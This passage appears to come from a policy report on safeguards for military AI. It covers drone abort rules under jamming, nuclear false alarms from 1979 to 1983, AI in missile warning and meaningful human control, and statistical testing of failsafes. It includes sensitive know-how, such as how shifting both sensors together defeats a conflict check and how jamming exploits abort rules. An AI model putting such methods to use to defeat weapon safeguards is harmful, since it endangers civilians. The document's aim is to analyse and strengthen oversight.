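|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuated front line | 40 | 2 | 36 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| Road through a town | 4 | 200 | 3.6 | 20 | 85% |

The software and the permitted target types are the same in both places, so most of the protection comes from the choice of area. That protection depends on the drone navigating accurately, and an enemy may also be jamming or spoofing its navigation signals. A time limit helps because a place that was empty at dawn may be busy by noon.

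An abort rule gives civilians the most protection when nobody can watch the target any longer, but it also lets the enemy stop attacks by jamming the link. The closest available estimate of how much military effectiveness would be lost is CSIS's success rate of 10 to 20% for drones without onboard guidance, most of which also cannot attack after losing the link. This overstates the loss, because guidance would still help a drone with an abort rule hit moving targets while its link worked. Friendly jamming and hills would also trigger the rule, so many attacks would be cancelled without any enemy action.

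### Whether to continue or abort

A disagreement between the radar and the camera gives the system a new reason to doubt the target, whereas a lost link only prevents the operator from reacting to changes. When the link fails, the evidence for the target is as good as it was a second earlier, so an approval is still sound at first but becomes less reliable with time.

For the hypothetical attack drone discussed earlier, a wrong strike was 20 times as bad as a missed one, so the drone should attack only if the strike is at least 95% likely to be right. Suppose the operator's approval is 98% likely to be right at first, and each second without a link adds a 0.1% chance that civilians come near or that the software starts following the wrong object. The probability falls below the threshold after about 29 seconds, or 800 metres of flight at 100 kilometres an hour. A drone that locked on from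 500 metres away should therefore continue, while one that locked on from 1 kilometre should abort. On an empty stretch of front where the risk per second is a tenth as high, the same approval would stay above the threshold for nearly five minutes. Designers could give each approval an expiry time, which commanders would set before launch according to the risk in the area.

The military case for letting a jammed drone continue its mission is strongest when the approval is recent and specific. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to keep them out of direct combat. CSIS points out that when missions succeed in fewer attempts, the enemy has fewer chances to find and attack the crew. If drones always aborted when jammed, Russian units could protect their most valuable equipment with portable jammers, and Ukrainian crews would have to take greater risks or use heavier weapons that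 might be less precise.

CSIS argues more broadly in a 2026 paper that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement of its autonomous drones. This is a good reason for the United States to run experiments, which CSIS recommends holding in training exercises, but a much weaker reason to let a drone choose its own targets near civilians. CSIS also says that no country had fielded a drone that carries out every step by itself, although Russia's V2U came closest.

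The case against continuing is partly about responsibility. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that once jamming cuts the link, only what people did before launch can count towards liability. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. Others reply that commanders are already responsible for the weapons they launch and for taking precautions beforehand.

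Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument is most convincing for drones that search for a type of object after losing contact. It applies less well to a drone whose pilot saw a particular tank and approved an attack on it, because investigators can ask what the pilot saw and whether the decision was reasonable. French policy makes a similar distinction. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reports that France bans lethal autonomous weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control".

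A drone that loses its link should therefore be allowed to finish an attack on a target that a person has recently approved, but not to search for a new one. An exception might be reasonable where commanders have good reason to believe there are no civilians. Even there, the drone would need to be able to recognise soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, whom the laws of war protect. Kokhanovskyy's description of the Bakhmut test does not indicate that the drones could do this.

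Lost links also make it harder to find out what happened. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. The Zaporizhzhia investigation was a partial exception, because some drones failed to explode and experts could read an unencrypted computer. Ukraine encrypts its own guidance software so that Russia cannot copy it, but this would also block a similar investigation by outsiders. A force could still keep a copy of each drone's software, target types and area limits at base. It would show what the drone was allowed to attack, but not what its camera captured after the link failed.

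## How nuclear early warning uses independent sensors and human judgment

Unlike the operator of a jammed drone, officers who judge a missile warning usually keep their links and displays. But they have only minutes to decide whether the warning is real, and a mistake could start a nuclear war. For decades, nuclear forces have compared sensors and referred disagreements between them to people, and declassified documents show how this worked in several false alarms.

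American warning officers rely on dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile warning with two sensors that depend on different physical effects. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the Cold War version, in which infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars later tracked the missile. A warning is more credible when both sensors report it, because sunlight that looks like rocket exhaust to a satellite produces no radar echo, and falling space debris that returns an echo has no burning motor.

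Even when the sensors agree, they confirm only that somebody has launched a rocket. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway and apparently triggered an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators probably never received the notice, Podvig (2025) thinks in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. A satellite could not have exposed this mistake, because the rocket and its heat were real.

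### How much time confirmation leaves

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to the National Security Archive's declassified document collection *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars gave about 15. The president had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The table adds six minutes for officers to assess the radar data, roughly the time they needed during a false alarm in 1979.

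| Minutes after launch | Event | Minutes until impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Satellites detect the rocket motors | 25 to 30 |
| 15 | Radar detects the missiles | 15 |
| 21 | Officers finish their assessment | 9 |
| 24 to 28 | The president decides | 2 to 6 |

Waiting for radar confirmation uses up half the missiles' flight time, after which a launch order would have only a few minutes to reach the missile crews. Officers can start assessing a satellite warning as soon as it arrives, but a lack of radar detections doesn't show that the warning is false until any missiles would be within radar range.

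A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time. On October 3, 1979, a radar detected an old rocket body falling from orbit and falsely indicated such a missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", though the president's decision alone could have taken that long.

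### How often two sensors raise a false alarm together

Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each produce ten false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. (All the figures in this calculation are invented.) Two alarms overlap if the second begins within ten minutes before or after the first, a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if the alarms are independent, the expected number of overlaps per year is:

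10 × 10 × 20 / 525,600 = 0.0038

That is one joint false alarm about every 263 years. But if 1% of one system's false alarms share a cause with the other's, the shared causes alone produce 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 joint alarms a year, or one every ten years. Nearly all the joint alarms then come from common-cause failures, even though their rate seems negligible.

The last column below assumes that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years and that both systems always detect it.

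| False alarms with a shared cause | One joint false alarm every | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 263 years | 21% |
| 0.1% | 72 years | 7% |
| 1% | 10 years | 1% |
| 5% | 2 years | 0.2% |

Even with perfectly independent sensors, most joint alarms would be false, because real attacks are so rare. A joint alarm is much more likely to be real during a political crisis. In a week when the chance of an attack is 1%, a joint alarm from systems that share 1% of their false alarms would be about 83% likely to be real. This probability depends mostly on the officers' view of the crisis, which neither sensor can measure.

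Resolving each alarm in one minute instead of ten would make chance overlaps ten times rarer, but it would not prevent alarms that overlap because they share a cause.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. In a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a test scenario had accidentally entered the live warning display.

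Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Within 60 seconds, they noticed that the information did not fit a real attack, since the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

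Accounts of the military response differ more. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote his memo much closer to the events, but as defence secretary he also had reason to reassure the president. Ten fighters did take off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, and its officers later told Senator Hart that the request had failed for lack of money.

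The next alarms came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In mid-1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timing. On May 28, the error lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. On June 3, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed.

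According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. But SAC's crews did not stand down until 33 minutes after the alarm began, which is longer than an intercontinental missile's flight.

The delay in ending the alert did little harm because the crews could switch off their engines. Starting them was a reasonable default because it made the bombers more likely to survive a real attack and did not commit anyone to retaliate. It was still risky because Soviet officers might have noticed the preparations and raised their own alert. An American official could not promise journalists that such a chain reaction was impossible.

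On June 6, NORAD reproduced the fault on purpose. A software fix had been installed after the first alarm, but it did not catch the new one, and SAC's crews started their engines again, this time for a 17-minute alert. SAC then required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

In these cases, the false data came from computers and communications equipment, while the sensors worked correctly. The alarms therefore show the value of a second route for the data, but they show little about how people would respond if a satellite and a radar both reported something false. The sensors' failure to detect an attack reassured officers because they knew the sensors were working. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes this reassurance as the satellites' most important function up to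 that time.

One account makes the human safeguard look less secure. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

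Gates and the National Security Archive date the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour of the call fits June 3 well, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, one of the president's closest advisers believed the warning after the officers handling it had begun to doubt it. Carter might still have asked for confirmation.

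### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the satellite control centre. Podvig writes that the computer automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command and that the crew checked the equipment and software without finding a fault. However, the satellites' visual picture did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false.

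Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. At first this was weak evidence, because the radars would not have detected real missiles until minutes later. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not begin one with only a handful of missiles, and that the new satellite system was unreliable. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

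Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger, because the alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff and others would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they had believed it, the next step would have been a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. Soviet procedure then called for waiting for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's argument is persuasive, but its evidence comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, because almost no Soviet documents about such accidents are available.

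| Alarm | What failed | What other evidence showed | Who judged it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | Test data entered the live display | Working satellites and radars had detected nothing | Officers at several command posts | Under 6 or about 8 minutes |
| June 3, 1980 | A chip changed zeros to twos | No sensor detections, and the displays disagreed | Officers at several command posts | Minutes to judge, 33 to stand down |
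| June 6, 1980 | The same chip | No sensor detections | NORAD, which immediately reported no confidence in the displays | 17 minutes to stand down |
| September 26, 1983 | Software misread satellite data | No visual confirmation and nothing on radar | Petrov, then higher command | No official timeline |

In all these cases, people could compare the alarm with evidence that did not depend on the failed part. They also knew roughly what a real attack should look like. A rule that refers conflicting evidence to people works much less well without these advantages. If the test scenario in 1979 had also generated matching satellite and radar displays, the officers would have had far less reason to doubt the alarm.

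Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles also has a weakness, because it would have favoured the wrong answer if somebody had launched a few missiles by accident or in a deliberately small attack.

### Why past successes are a biased sample

These alarms are weak evidence that human judgment works, because any surviving record will mostly contain successes. If officers had made the worst possible mistake, few people might have been left to study it. Dramatic successes like Petrov's are also easier to remember than routine ones.

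Hart and Goldwater provide a better sample. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None led to the final type of conference, which brings in the president. Even if officers had a 1% chance of wrongly escalating each case, they would get through 147 cases without a mistake 23% of the time. At about 100 cases a year, that error rate would mean one serious misjudgment a year on average.

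Serious alarms are too rare to give a useful estimate of how often people misjudge them. Only four of the warnings reached the second level, a threat assessment conference, although *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), counts June 6 as a fifth. Even if people misjudged 40% of such cases, they would get four in a row right 13% of the time.

Podvig describes a rare case that includes a failure of human judgment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake, and that one put its unit on alert. A failure rate of about 3% is low when others can reverse the order, but it would be alarming if nobody could.

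Hart and Goldwater concluded that the 1980 alarms had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war, but the GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are probably right about those days, since several more steps stood between starting an engine and launching a weapon. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a stronger case for concern by asking what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis.

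The record also contains no real attack, so it cannot show how often officers would dismiss one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a genuine attack that began amid stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

### Whether leaders have to answer before impact

Much of the time pressure comes from plans to launch missiles before an enemy can destroy them. A country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can make waiting its default, which is safer.

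Odom argued in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify an immediate launch, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. After the June 1980 alarms, his *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* called for forces that could respond at a time the president chose, instead of in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". The Soviet Union had designed its main procedure around a similar idea. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack but that these could still destroy 80 American targets.

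An attack could kill the leaders or cut their communications before they gave an order, so Odom wanted better protection for both. This would be expensive, but it would reduce the danger from every kind of false alarm, including those in which all the sensors agree.

Russia's current position is less clear. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. A 2024 revision also covers a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the older practice of waiting has survived, because the reasons for it have not changed.

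### What AI could add to warning

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) write that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to identify missile launches, detect preparations for them or select a response. Supporters of using AI to identify launches expect it to reduce errors and give leaders more time to think.

A learning system could plausibly make fewer errors. Hart and Goldwater explain that satellites compare each heat source with signatures recorded from Soviet missiles, and that natural events can look similar. American officers held 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months, nearly seven a day, to deal with harmless detections and changes to the sensors. These detections would give a learning system plenty of examples of false alarms, and better software might have handled the lighting that caused the Soviet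 satellites' false alarm in 1983.

Nobody has ever recorded a mass nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a model on test launches and simulations. The model might then learn to recognise simulated attacks, and the 1979 test scenario could have matched its training data perfectly.

Shared training data could also undo the sensors' independence. Suppose one model interprets satellite images and another interprets radar tracks, and engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks. The sensors would still measure different things, but both models might misinterpret the same unusual event. If this raised the share of false alarms with a common cause from 1% to 5%, joint false alarms would happen every two years instead of every ten.

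Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more time. A system can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the latest alarm. For example, a system that wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 possible threats would make that mistake about once a decade at the American rate of possible threats in 1979 and 1980. AI can also make errors that a person would easily avoid, and its reasoning is often opaque. Because the stakes are so high, people would have to check its answer. In another invented example, if AI cut the initial assessment from six minutes to one but checking it took seven, leaders would have two minutes less than before.

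This objection assumes that checking the AI takes longer than checking the present system. It may not take longer if the software displays the original satellite and radar data next to its conclusion. It is much more likely to take longer if the software merges everything into a single answer such as "attack, 97%". In 1980, officers caught the error partly because different command posts had different numbers, a clue they would have lost if the system had made every screen agree.

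Greater reliability could also increase automation bias. Soviet operators expected malfunctions and interpreted strange signals with that in mind. Officers would probably lose this habit after years of working with an almost perfect AI system.

AI may therefore be best used to look for reasons to doubt a warning, such as a resemblance to a training exercise or a natural event. Officers could check a specific reason quickly, and the system could be trained on thousands of harmless detections. The system might still lead officers to dismiss a real attack, but that mistake is less dangerous for a country that can safely wait to respond.

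### What human control of nuclear weapons covers

Amoroso and colleagues write that the major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear provision in the US Senate committee's draft defence bill follows the same principle. This restraint has some precedent. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a mode in which a reserve command post would order a launch automatically after detecting nuclear explosions and losing contact with the leadership. Podvig finds that the idea lacked enough support and that the system never operated that way.

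A rule that requires a person to make the final decision is valuable, but it does not cover how leaders learn that an attack is under way. Suppose AI software reports 200 missiles, estimates that leaders have six minutes left and recommends retaliation, and the president approves. That satisfies the rule, even if nobody had time to check the report. Russia's phrase "reliable data" leaves the same gap, because it does not specify who or what must establish that the data are reliable.

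Amoroso and colleagues propose extended meaningful human control, which adapts an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. Under this standard, a person's signature counts as control only if that person can judge whether the system has correctly interpreted its data, form an informed view of its recommendations, consider the likely effects of acting on them and reject bad advice.

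To achieve this, they propose displays designed around human limits, clear responsibility at each level of command, and training that encourages scepticism about the system. They also want designers to slow down the most important decisions. This is hard to do when a missile is due in 15 minutes, unless leaders have already accepted that they can wait until after impact to decide.

The concept would be more useful with a measurable standard. Amoroso and colleagues do not specify how many minutes an officer needs or how much of the original data the officer must be able to inspect. A treaty or military manual could require that data from each type of sensor reach the duty officer by at least one route that bypasses the AI. It could also bar the models that interpret different sensors from sharing training data. However, the secrecy around warning systems would make either rule hard for another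 country to verify.

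## How the safeguards are tested and how much the tests prove

A government can test its own safeguards, though it cannot easily check another country's warning system. The tests have to cover the AI model, the run-time monitor, the default action and the operator, because any one of them can fail while the others work. Testers therefore need to run the whole system, with a real crew, under the kind of interference an enemy would use.

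*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Pentagon's rules for testing AI under realistic combat conditions. Testers must try the model together with the rest of the system and its users, and measure how well users can predict the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions its designers expected. They must also hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, so that nobody can tune the model to the test.

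The manual sets no pass mark, so each programme decides how good its results must be. Until test methods mature, it also excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI, including language models such as Claude.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a failsafe has the same chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could plausibly be after a clean run, testers look for the value that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

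(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly *p* = 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or ten months at ten flights a day. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. A short run without failures proves little, because a failsafe that fails once in 100 uses still has a 74% chance of passing 30 trials in a row.

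The trials also have to be independent. If ten flights yield 3,000 video frames, but the weather, target and sensor fault stay the same throughout each flight, the frames provide evidence closer to that of ten trials than of 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate after ten trials without a failure is 26%.

The conditions of the trials matter as much as their number. If only 60 of 3,000 clean trials took place under heavy jamming, the bound for heavy jamming is 4.9%. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recommends planning tests so that each one yields as much information as possible, an approach its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls design of experiments. Testers might fly 160 missions, split evenly among every combination of jamming, fog, darkness and decoys. They could then estimate the effect of jamming by comparing the 80 missions with jamming to the 80 without it, and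 do the same for fog. But they would still have only ten missions for each exact combination.

An enemy does not choose conditions at random, however. A model might fail in one ordinary scene out of 1,000, and an enemy who learns what triggers the failure could reproduce it around every target. Forces therefore also need a red team, a group that plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses. A red team that finds nothing in a month provides reassurance but not a failure rate.

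### When old results stop applying

Retraining produces a different model, even on the same data, because training involves chance. Strictly speaking, the count of trials without a failure then restarts from zero. A small change probably leaves most behaviour intact, but the 3/*n* formula doesn't account for this, so testers have to judge how much of the old evidence still applies.

Test results are also weaker evidence of how a weapon will perform against new targets or on new terrain. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. It might do badly in the tropics, especially if engineers had repeatedly adjusted it to improve its European test results.

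Simulation can supply far more trials than a test range. DOT&E calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible", but insists that testers continuously compare simulations with physical tests. Suppose a simulated failsafe passes a million trials, and engineers then fly 100 of the same scenarios for real. Even if all 100 match the simulation, as many as 3% of real flights could still fail where the simulator predicts success. Testers can lower that figure by running more live trials, but not by running more simulated ones. Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving there are none, and it lets testers explore situations too dangerous to fly.

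### A test of a sensor-conflict failsafe

The hypothetical attack drone described earlier loses permission to fire when its radar and heat camera conflict. If the conflict persists, it consults its operator. To test this failsafe, engineers could take sensor recordings from flights where they know what was on the ground and alter the data in controlled ways, a method called fault injection. They would also replay unaltered recordings to count false alarms. The results below are invented.

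| Injected fault | Runs | Failsafe suspended fire | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2% false alarms |
| Radar position shifted | 300 | 297 | 1% missed |
| Heat camera image frozen | 300 | 270 | 10% missed |
| Both positions shifted together | 300 | 3 | 99% missed |

The failsafe caught 63% across all three faults, or 94.5% without the last row. A supplier could honestly report either number, so a buyer needs the separate results and the list of faults. A stricter threshold might catch more frozen images, but only an independent source of position would expose the shift in the last row, which affects both sensors equally.

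Testers then measure how long the drone keeps its permission to fire after they inject the fault. The average can be misleading. If 99 runs take one second and one takes 20, the average is only 1.2 seconds, but a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 800 metres in the slowest run. The test should also continue after the alarm, to check that the drone disarms, finds its way home without the spoofed signal and ignores an approval that arrives too late. Recordings cannot show all of this, so engineers would need to repeat some faults in flight.

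Finally, operators take part without knowing which runs contain a fault. Some runs must involve genuine targets, or a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose the drone follows a wrong target in 100 runs with conflicting sensors. The failsafe catches 90 of the conflicts and refers those targets to operators, who reject 80% of them, or 72. The drone still attacks in the other 28 runs, a figure that can't be calculated from either rate alone.

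When the test is repeated with the radio link jammed, the drone cannot contact a human, so it leaves in all 90 cases and attacks in only ten others. Jamming makes this design safer for bystanders, but the drone also abandons genuine targets whenever a conflict persists. A test that counted only wrongful attacks would miss those abandoned targets.

DOT&E writes that surveys are often the only way to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Testers should still count correct decisions separately.

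### What official bodies have published

No official failure rate for an AI weapon under jamming or deception seems to be public. Some results may be classified, but the tests are also immature. According to the web page for DARPA's *SABER*, a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI, researchers have mostly tried attacks on AI in simulations or tightly controlled settings. DARPA therefore considers the operational security risks "largely unknown". This uncertainty mainly concerns attacks designed to exploit a model's particular weaknesses, since jamming and decoys are common in war.

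According to DARPA's *SABER Proposer Day Presentation* (2025), SABER's red team will combine physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the AI itself, to find out whether this reveals more than a team without such techniques would. The test vehicles include a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, and a drone with visible-light and thermal cameras. DARPA expects the red team to consider effects on several sensors, so the tests could show how often a combined attack defeats a check that compares them.

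AFCEA, a military communications association, says the first exercise stage is planned to last nine months and include four exercises to set baseline measures. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA's public page lists no results.

The Pentagon also has trouble creating realistic interference. DOT&E lists electromagnetic warfare, unmanned systems, and air and missile defence among the areas where the department must close gaps in its testing capability. The closest public figures come from narrower trials, such as the Jammertest experiment with inexpensive navigation receivers.

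### After an update and in service

After an update, testers can run the old and new models on the same recorded cases. Suppose the old model gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong, including ten that the old model got right. The new model makes fewer errors overall, but experienced operators would not expect those ten. Testers should report new errors as well as the total. They also need fresh cases, because developers gradually learn what is in a test they have seen many times. The Department of Defense also wants the hidden test set to grow over time so that it covers more of the conditions in which forces will use the system.

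The same manual requires a plan for monitoring systems in service and criteria for retesting them, but lets each programme set the criteria. Waiting for failures before retesting would be too slow, because a weapon that fails once in 1,000 engagements and has 100 engagements a year will fail about once a decade. Sensor conflicts and abstentions are much more frequent. A classifier that normally abstains on 10% of images should abstain on about 50 out of 500. Eighty abstentions would be very unlikely by chance and could justify a retest.

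This kind of monitoring detects change but doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct. A model that confidently mislabels a new type of decoy may abstain no more often than before, so somebody still has to check a sample of its accepted answers against later evidence.

Testers must also support ways to return a misbehaving system to an earlier version or a safer mode. An earlier version is a poor choice if the enemy has learned to fool it, which may be why engineers updated it.

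Logs make retesting and investigation easier. For the hypothetical drone, they should contain each sensor's readings, the size of the disagreement, the threshold, the software version, every change of state, and what the operator saw and answered. The drone should also save data from flights with no alarm, because investigators need it to find conflicts that the failsafe missed.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

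The armed services run most operational tests themselves, and DOT&E checks their plans and evaluates the results independently for the defence secretary and Congress. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

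The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Before the cut, the office had 126 authorised civilian positions according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), but a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. By January 2026, the total in that table had risen from 30 to 45, so the office had regained some posts.

DOT&E also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on GAO's table, it had about three programmes per civilian position before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026, so the work per person grew even though the number of programmes fell by a third. Staff told GAO that they had been given programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months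 when work stopped on a support contract.

These judgments come from people whose office had just lost most of its staff, and GAO does not identify a defective weapon that got through testing as a result. Such a weapon would be hard to identify because the staff who would have documented its defects are gone. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

Faster ways of buying weapons may matter even more for AI. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this pathway to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

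By July 31, 2026, the Defense Department had taken DOT&E's unclassified annual reports off its public website. Readers now need a department access card to see them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A department official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

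That risk is plausible, but removing old reports does little to reduce it, because copies remain elsewhere. POGO, a watchdog group that has preserved the reports, argues that the law requires the department to publish unclassified versions. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. The fiscal 2026 defence act had already required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. As of June, DOT&E was still analysing whether its workforce matched its workload.

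### Readiness measures and technical regulation

Armed forces commonly rate new equipment on Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model could reach level 7 by working as a prototype in the field, then fail on inputs unlike its training data.

They propose five additional gates:

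- alignment with commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement
- justified confidence, based on test evidence
- governance, including oversight and a way to switch the system off
- data readiness
- human readiness, including training and procedures

A system would have to meet a minimum standard at every gate, so high accuracy could not make up for an untrained crew. The structure is sensible, but Browne and Bailey do not set the minimums. The 3/*n* formula could supply one for justified confidence, such as 300 trials under jamming without a failure. Alignment would be much harder to quantify, and Browne and Bailey accept that deciding how much is enough is partly a value judgment.

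Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for any system that needs machine learning to function, has the risks that come with it, and contributes to decisions about lethal force. Their definition covers software that only advises a commander, which Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out, and avoids the argument over whether a weapon is "fully autonomous". They want regulators to work with AI researchers and base rules on how models behave. They also note that no binding standards govern how countries validate military AI.

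The two proposals would work well together, since one identifies which systems need scrutiny and the other provides a way to judge whether each is ready. Either would be difficult to enforce between rivals. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how nuclear inspectors told two outwardly identical missiles apart by measuring neutrons. They know of no comparable measurement for AI. A country could show inspectors a thoroughly tested model and load a different one the next day.

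The main objection to stricter testing is that it slows adaptation in war. Sofia and colleagues point out that forces buy hardware over decades but may need to update AI models within hours or days. They cite Ukraine as evidence that rapid software changes can affect the fighting within months. If an enemy adopts new camouflage, a force that waits ten months for 3,000 trials will keep using a model that misses targets, and its soldiers may die as a result. *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), calls for "continuous test and evaluation" to support faster change.

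Browne and Bailey accept that extensive testing is expensive and causes delays, but consider it worthwhile because failures in combat can do so much harm. Their argument is strongest for software that selects or identifies targets near civilians or friendly troops, and weaker for an update that helps a surveillance drone save fuel.

Some of the delay is avoidable. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life than those of crewed systems. Engineers can also leave the failsafe unchanged when they update the model. Earlier tests of the failsafe then remain useful, as long as its inputs have not changed and it does not depend on the model's answers.

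A force could also release an update in stages. At ten flights a day, 30 trials without a failure take three days and put the highest plausible failure rate at 9.5%. That might be low enough to use the new model on an evacuated stretch of front, with an operator approving each target. After a month and 300 trials without a failure, the highest plausible rate would be 1%, which could still be too high to use the model on a road through a town.
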